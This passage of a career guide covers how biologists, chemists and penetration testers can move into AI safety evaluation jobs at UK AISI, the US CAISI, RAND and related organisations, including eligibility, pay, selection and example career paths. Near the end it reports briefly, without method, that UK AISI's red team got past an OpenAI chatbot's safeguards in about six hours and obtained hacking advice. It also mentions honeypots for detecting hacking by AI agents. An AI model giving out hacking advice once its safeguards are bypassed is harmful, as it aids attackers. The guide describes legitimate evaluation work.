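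For example, a French virologist who moved to London six years ago meets the open call's rule but has well under 10 years' residence. A British virologist who has just returned from four years in Boston has spent six of the last ten years in the UK, which meets the open call's rule but not the usual rule for SC. On GOV.UK, *United Kingdom Security Vetting* lists SC and DV among the five main levels of clearance, and both of UK AISI's postings refer applicants to GOV.UK for eligibility details. People with less than 10 years' residence may want to ask UK AISI which rule it will apply to them before ruling themselves out.

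Nationality rules differ between UK postings too. For the cyber researcher post, the eligible groups include UK and Irish nationals, Commonwealth nationals with the right to work in the UK, and many EU nationals with settled or pre-settled status. UK AISI could not sponsor visas for that recruitment round. For the virologist post, UK AISI says it may be able to hire people of any nationality. The application form includes a question about whether the applicant is a citizen of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing arrangement, but no explanation of how the answer affects eligibility.

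### Pay and conditions

UK AISI makes up each salary from a base and a technical allowance. It pays a further 28.97% of the base into the employee's pension. The virologist posting gives these bands, from which the pension contribution follows:

| Level | Base plus allowance | Base | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £13,719 |
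| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £21,613 |

The split between base and allowance therefore affects what an offer is worth. In the more recent open call, the Level 4 base is higher, at £48,540, so the employer contributes £343 more a year, although the total is still £85,000 to £95,000.

The cyber researcher posting is inconsistent with this. UK AISI advertised a salary of £85,000 and a pension contribution of £24,624, which is 28.97% of the whole salary. The same rate applied only to the £42,495 base would give about £12,311. Anyone with an offer would need to ask which figure applies.

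The three US posts from 2026 had the same pay range. The jobs advertised in February offered less security than a permanent government post. NIST advertised appointments that it could extend for up to four years, and warned that new staff might have to serve a one-year trial. Their employment would then end unless they received written certification that keeping them was in the public interest.

Location may also matter. The 2024 biologist could work from anywhere in the US, but CAISSI staff now generally work in person in Washington or San Francisco. UK AISI's virologist has to live in the UK, spend at least three days a week in the London office and work at least nine days a fortnight.

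### How the institutes select people

Applicants for the virologist post go through six stages. They first send a CV and answer short questions. After a light screening interview, they receive a take-home exercise that tests their subject expertise and judgement. They then discuss their answers with one of the institute's specialists. The fifth stage is a behavioural interview covering communication, judgement and teamwork, and the last is a 30-minute conversation with senior leaders.

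UK AISI's posting does not describe the exercise. Given the duties, an applicant might have to criticise an evaluation or decide whether a model's answer would work in a laboratory. In the follow-up interview, the specialist can ask why the applicant made each choice, which would make it harder to pass with an answer written by someone else or by an AI model. The biological models post has the same six stages, and the cybersecurity engineer process also includes a take-home test and a discussion of it.

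The February US postings were more bureaucratic. NIST read only the first two pages of a résumé and checked them against the published qualifications, so a scientist had to show the required year of experience, with dates and hours, on those pages. NIST used direct-hire authority, a faster procedure for jobs with a severe shortage of candidates. It sent everyone who met the minimum qualifications to the selecting official without ranking them.

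The rules on using AI in applications also differ. UK AISI lets applicants use it to support their application as long as everything is true and comes from their own experience. NIST included four optional, unscored narrative questions and asked applicants to certify that they had written their answers without AI or a consultant.

### Who is hiring now

CAISI had no openings on any of its six teams, including Chem/Bio and Cyber, when NIST last updated its careers page on 30 September 2026. One team, Applied Systems, takes part in a research associateship programme run through the National Academies, with application rounds in February and August. That team studies how AI performs in real use, including how much it improves people's productivity. The programme may suit a scientist interested in uplift studies, but it does not lead to weapons-related testing work.

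The centre has also had unstable leadership. Collin Burns became director in April 2026 and lost the job within days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks.

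The centre still had no permanent head by 8 November, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was running it as well as NIST. The same story reports staff departures and puts the centre's annual budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's. The departures leave jobs to fill, but the centre may be slow to fill them with little money and no permanent head.

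UK AISI is the better prospect, although the deadline for both August posts passed on 6 September. Its open call for the chemical and biological team was still online in late November. UK AISI keeps respondents' details and contacts them if a suitable role comes up, so the call is not itself a vacancy. The cyber team had a similar call in summer 2026, *Expression of Interest- Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team*. More chemical and biological posts seem likely, because UK AISI said in August that the team would greatly expand its evaluations and research over the following year.

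## How do laboratory and security scientists move into this work, and what are they advised to do?

NIST wanted a year's experience of evaluating AI systems for its 2026 job for a biologist to work on language models, and UK AISI wants a virologist who has already assessed the risks of new technologies. Few scientists get either kind of experience in laboratory work. Penetration testers don't need a machine learning background for UK AISI's cyber posts, but some will lack the Python skills, and many American testers will lack the security clearance that NIST wanted. Laboratory scientists and penetration testers can both fill these gaps in other jobs first.

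### Routes into the work

Part-time consulting is the easiest route to combine with a laboratory job. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, for example, advertised for *Plant Biology / Pathology Methods Consultants (part-time)* to check how accurately AI assistants solve laboratory problems. The work is remote with no fixed hours, and SecureBio was especially interested in graduate students and postdocs. Consultants get practice in judging models' answers, which NIST counts as relevant experience. But at ten hours a week, a consultant would need about four years to gain the equivalent of one full-time year.

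This kind of work may also become scarcer as models surpass the experts who grade them. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* describes the organisation's work on prediction tasks, which use experimental results instead of expert judgement to check whether the model was right.

AI companies also pay outsiders. OpenAI's "bio bounty" programme gives awards to researchers who test its models' biological safeguards. Researchers can apply, and OpenAI's job posting for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* includes inviting known experts among the duties. The job itself asks for at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, but experience of evaluating AI is a bonus. A senior biodefence scientist who has never tested a model therefore has a better chance of getting this job than they would have had with NIST's 2026 biologist posting.

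Government contractors may be the best route for Americans who need a clearance. Signature Science has an agreement with CAISSI, signed under the centre's previous name, to test the chemical and biological capabilities of AI models before release. The firm's chemical and biological threat experts probe models and look for scientifically flawed answers. A contractor can also sponsor a clearance if the work needs one, so a scientist could gain a clearance and experience testing AI models, NIST's two scarcest requirements, in the same job.

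RAND, a large US research organisation, employs full-time evaluators and asks for less AI experience than NIST. A PhD without further experience was enough for the lowest grade in RAND's job advertisement *AI Biosecurity Evaluations Research Scientist* (2025), which listed Python and machine learning as advantages rather than requirements. Evaluators work out how someone might cause serious harm, design and run tests of the difficult steps, and brief policymakers. These duties are close to the experience NIST wanted, so a year at RAND could provide most of it.

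RAND has also advertised two residencies that require at least three years' relevant work after a PhD. One is a senior job running its biological risk work, with a team of more than five people and over $10 million in funding. RAND prefers machine learning experience for this job but does not require it. The other residency, described in RAND's *Biosecurity Research Resident*, concerns biological AI tools, and applicants must have used machine learning in biological or chemical research.

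RAND names UK AISI and the US Commerce Department among the places where former staff have gone, but gives no numbers. It prefers people who can obtain a US security clearance but does not require this, so a resident could finish the term without a clearance.

Fellowships are shorter and give newcomers a supervisor. In one stream of MATS, a research training programme, UK AISI staff mentor fellows on subjects including tests of dangerous capabilities, according to MATS's *UKAISI Red-Team*. The forum post *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* lists newer options for biologists, including a biodefence fellowship at Pivotal and programmes on AI and biology run by SPAR and CBAI. It also lists career-transition grants from the training organisation BlueDot Impact and the funder Coefficient Giving.

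NIST's research associateships are less useful for this purpose, because the only participating CAISI team does not do weapons-related testing. Johns Hopkins University has advertised a separate position that supports NIST and applies machine learning to measurement in synthetic biology. This position would suit a biologist who wants to work on biological AI models but has to learn the computing first.

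Staff at defence and public health agencies may be able to join UK AISI without resigning. In its virologist posting, UK AISI mentions secondments, in which an employer temporarily lends out an employee, and warns that benefits may differ. It also values experience at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the UK Health Security Agency. Scientists from these bodies may already have security clearance and a record of assessing biological threats, and would mainly have to learn about AI. Publicly named examples of laboratory scientists on secondment are hard to find.

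Security specialists in the UK can also move into related government research. In June 2026 The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, advertised for researchers to study how attackers could use AI. The researchers design controlled experiments, build prototypes and brief government partners. Deep machine learning knowledge is optional, and professional certificates or practical experience can replace a degree. Applicants must be eligible for Developed Vetting (DV), a high-level security clearance, so those hired would probably gain that clearance as well as relevant research experience.

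### Four people who made the move

Public biographies list people's jobs in order but seldom explain what they had to learn. Four examples are also too few to show a usual path, especially since only one of the four has been on staff at a government institute.

Jeffrey Lee is a molecular biologist with a PhD from Princeton. For his dissertation, he used computer screening and laboratory assays to search the gut microbiome for small proteins that affect how microbes interact with each other and with their host. According to RAND's *Jeffrey Lee*, he then studied the international governance of AI and biology as a science diplomacy fellow and led the creation of a biosecurity education resource for a research consortium. He joined RAND as a technology and security policy fellow and now designs AI evaluations there as a biology expert.

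The RAND fellowship seems to have got him in, but he had already worked on biosecurity and AI policy. His experience of computer screening probably applied to the new work too. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents could begin to use specialised biological software, which might let people with less expertise use it.

Nelly Mak's route appears more direct. According to MATS's *Nelly Mak*, Mak completed a PhD on the natural hosts of viruses that spread from animals to people, did postdoctoral research on HIV, and now works on evaluations and safeguards at SecureBio. The short biography lists no machine learning training or policy fellowship, although it may leave them out.

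The security example is a researcher who works under the name Reworr. Between 2021 and 2024, Reworr worked mainly as a penetration tester and also analysed web security. Reworr's first AI project, built during a 2024 fellowship at Apart Research, was a honeypot (a decoy system that attracts attackers) for detecting hacking by AI agents. The project was a runner-up for a prize in BlueDot Impact's AI alignment course.

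Reworr then evaluated models' hacking abilities at the non-profit Palisade Research and wrote test attacks on language models as a contractor. In 2026 a MATS fellowship led to research within UK AISI's red team, in a training position rather than a staff post. Reworr's security skills carried over almost unchanged. Reworr had competed in capture-the-flag contests since 2016, and later entered GPT-5 in one of the year's hardest contests, where the model beat 93% of human teams. Reworr did have to gain practice in building and running AI agents.

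Anastasia Lambrou worked in public health and government before becoming the chemical and biological lead at CAISI, the US centre. According to Institute for Progress' *Anastasia Lambrou*, she was a scientist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where she served in the Epidemic Intelligence Service. She also advised the White House on pandemic prevention and held roles at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and a biodefence commission. The biography does not cover how she was recruited or what she had to learn about AI. Her government experience fits the centre's interest in people who can work with other agencies.

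### How much machine learning to learn

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, tells experienced security professionals to start applying immediately. Its *AI security* argues that the AI knowledge they need is mostly conceptual, and that they can teach it to themselves or learn it at work. Learning to think like an attacker takes much longer. The UK and US cyber postings are consistent with this advice, as none of them requires machine learning.

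80,000 Hours does not include programming among the skills it recommends, but UK AISI requires strong Python for both of its cyber posts. OpenAI also requires applicants for its *Red Team Specialist* role to write code, whether they are experts in cybersecurity with a working knowledge of AI evaluation or the reverse. A penetration tester who cannot automate a test should probably learn to do so before studying how neural networks work.

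Biologists are advised to keep one deep specialism and become broadly familiar with the rest of the field. 80,000 Hours' *Biorisk research, strategy, and policy* adds that people later in their careers seldom need to retrain from scratch. A virologist applying to UK AISI can follow this advice, because the institute wants fluency in AI but doesn't require a background in AI research. The advice would mislead someone who wants to test biological AI models, because both institutes and RAND require practical machine learning experience for that work. Biologists therefore need to choose between these two kinds of job before deciding what to study.

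Chemists have much less advice to go on. *An AI4Chemist's perspective on biosecurity*, by a chemist who has also worked for AI start-ups, reports that people in AI safety often assume a chemist works on biosecurity.

### Whether to build a small public evaluation

A small project is a good way for scientists to find out whether the work suits them. 80,000 Hours recommends "cheap tests" of a possible career, and a hackathon is one of the easiest to try. BlueDot Impact's *AI x Bio Hackathon* required no biosecurity experience. Its organisers invited the best teams to apply their work further through the Apart fellowship, where Reworr built the honeypot.

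A public project also gives applicants work to show employers. RAND asks for a writing sample and has accepted optional code samples, and the Alan Turing Institute counts open-source tools and capture-the-flag results as research output. But a weekend project is far less than the year of evaluation work that NIST required.

Biologists also have to choose the project's subject carefully. UK AISI wants people who can handle dangerous information discreetly, so a public list of questions about pathogens could count against an applicant. A safer project would use 30 questions about harmless cloning mistakes. The biologist could write a rubric, ask a colleague to mark the answers independently, and publish their disagreements along with the scores. This would demonstrate much of what the institutes look for.

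### Whether to finish the PhD

Advisers differ on how quickly to move into this work. 80,000 Hours urges people early in their security careers to specialise quickly and start as soon as they can, because it considers the problem urgent. *On-ramps into biosecurity*, an older guide, says that people who first build a career in a neighbouring field may be better placed when they switch, although this route can take longer.

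The postings favour biologists who finish their PhD. For the lowest grade of its 2025 evaluator job, RAND accepted a PhD alone, a master's degree with three years' relevant experience, or a bachelor's degree with five. A student two years from finishing a PhD would therefore qualify sooner by staying than by leaving with a master's and doing three years of relevant work. UK AISI lets applicants for its virologist job offer equivalent practical experience instead, but a student who leaves early is unlikely to have it.

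Biology students who want to test biological AI models should also include such models in their research. NIST wanted a year of research experience for its post in this area, and did not count the degree itself.

Security specialists have little reason to start a PhD for these jobs. The UK cyber postings list no degree requirement, and NIST accepted a suitable bachelor's degree.

### When to seek clearance

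80,000 Hours advises security professionals that being able to get a clearance keeps important options open. UK AISI sponsors clearance for successful applicants, so candidates need to protect their eligibility but don't need to hold a clearance before applying. Someone planning several years abroad should check the residence rules first. The Alan Turing Institute says its security roles typically need five to ten years' continuous residence in the UK or a NATO country, while UK AISI mentions only the UK. Time spent in the US might therefore count for the Turing Institute but not for UK AISI.

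Some US jobs require a current security clearance on application, so applicants cannot wait for the employer to sponsor them. An American who wants one of these jobs would do better to spend a few years at a contractor or security agency first. Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, says people with deep national security or intelligence experience are especially needed in work on AI and biological risks.

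For government evaluation work, the UK is a more practical choice than the US for almost everyone eligible to work there, because CAISI employs only US citizens and was not hiring in September 2026. 80,000 Hours ranks the US first for AI security work and the UK second, which may be right for the field as a whole.

### Whether evaluation is the right job

Some advisers would prefer biologists to do work other than evaluations. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* predicts that evaluations will be useful mostly for frightening politicians. Developers cannot enforce safeguards on a model that anyone can download and modify, so finding a weakness may not lead to a fix. It favours having more people build defences against biological attacks, where there are plans and money but too few people to lead large projects.

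This argument has some merit for open models. For models that companies keep on their own servers, evaluators can point to changes that followed their work. UK AISI's red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The companies try to fix such problems and report back. A biologist who mainly wants to build things may still be happier in biodefence.

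### What the move costs

AI companies pay more for the same skills. OpenAI offers $158,400 to $320,000 for its biosafety specialist and $198,000 to $320,000 for its cyber specialist, both with equity. The lowest salary for the cyber role is slightly above the top of NIST's 2026 range, $197,200. The New York Times reports that UK AISI pays staff below senior leadership at most £145,000, or about $195,000, and that many staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars to work there. Those offers probably went mainly to AI researchers, since OpenAI's advertised salaries for biology and security specialists are far lower.

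Pay varies widely among research organisations. RAND's residencies pay $141,800 to $267,100, more than NIST at both ends of the range. The Alan Turing Institute offered £45,505 to £51,465. The lowest salary at UK AISI, £65,000, is about 26% above that maximum. A security specialist who takes the Turing job for the experience and vetting may give up a lot of income for two years.

Many of these jobs are also temporary. The Turing post lasts two years. RAND's appointments start at one or two years, can be extended to three, and may lead to longer-term employment. NIST's February 2026 posts could last up to four years. Some UK AISI staff describe their time there as a "tour of duty", which suggests they do not expect to stay.

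Scientists without publications could find it difficult to return to a university. UK AISI advertises opportunities to publish, but it keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain companies and government agencies. CAISSI had stopped publishing its research by November 2026. CAISI gave highly cited publications as one example of leadership for the higher grade of its biological AI post, so unpublished work could also hold someone back within the field. RAND lets applicants whose work has restrictions on sharing submit a summary of less than a page as their writing sample. Its evaluators can also publish, as Lee and colleagues did.

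Laboratory scientists who take these jobs are likely to lose practice at the bench. UK AISI's virologist works at least nine days a fortnight, and the listed duties include no regular laboratory work. That leaves at most one working day a fortnight for experiments elsewhere. The institute gives staff five days a year for learning and development, which could cover a short laboratory course but not a research project. No good public evidence shows how quickly evaluators' practical skills fade or how many evaluators return to laboratory research. Scientists who are unsure about leaving the bench can try part-time consulting first or ask their employer about a secondment.
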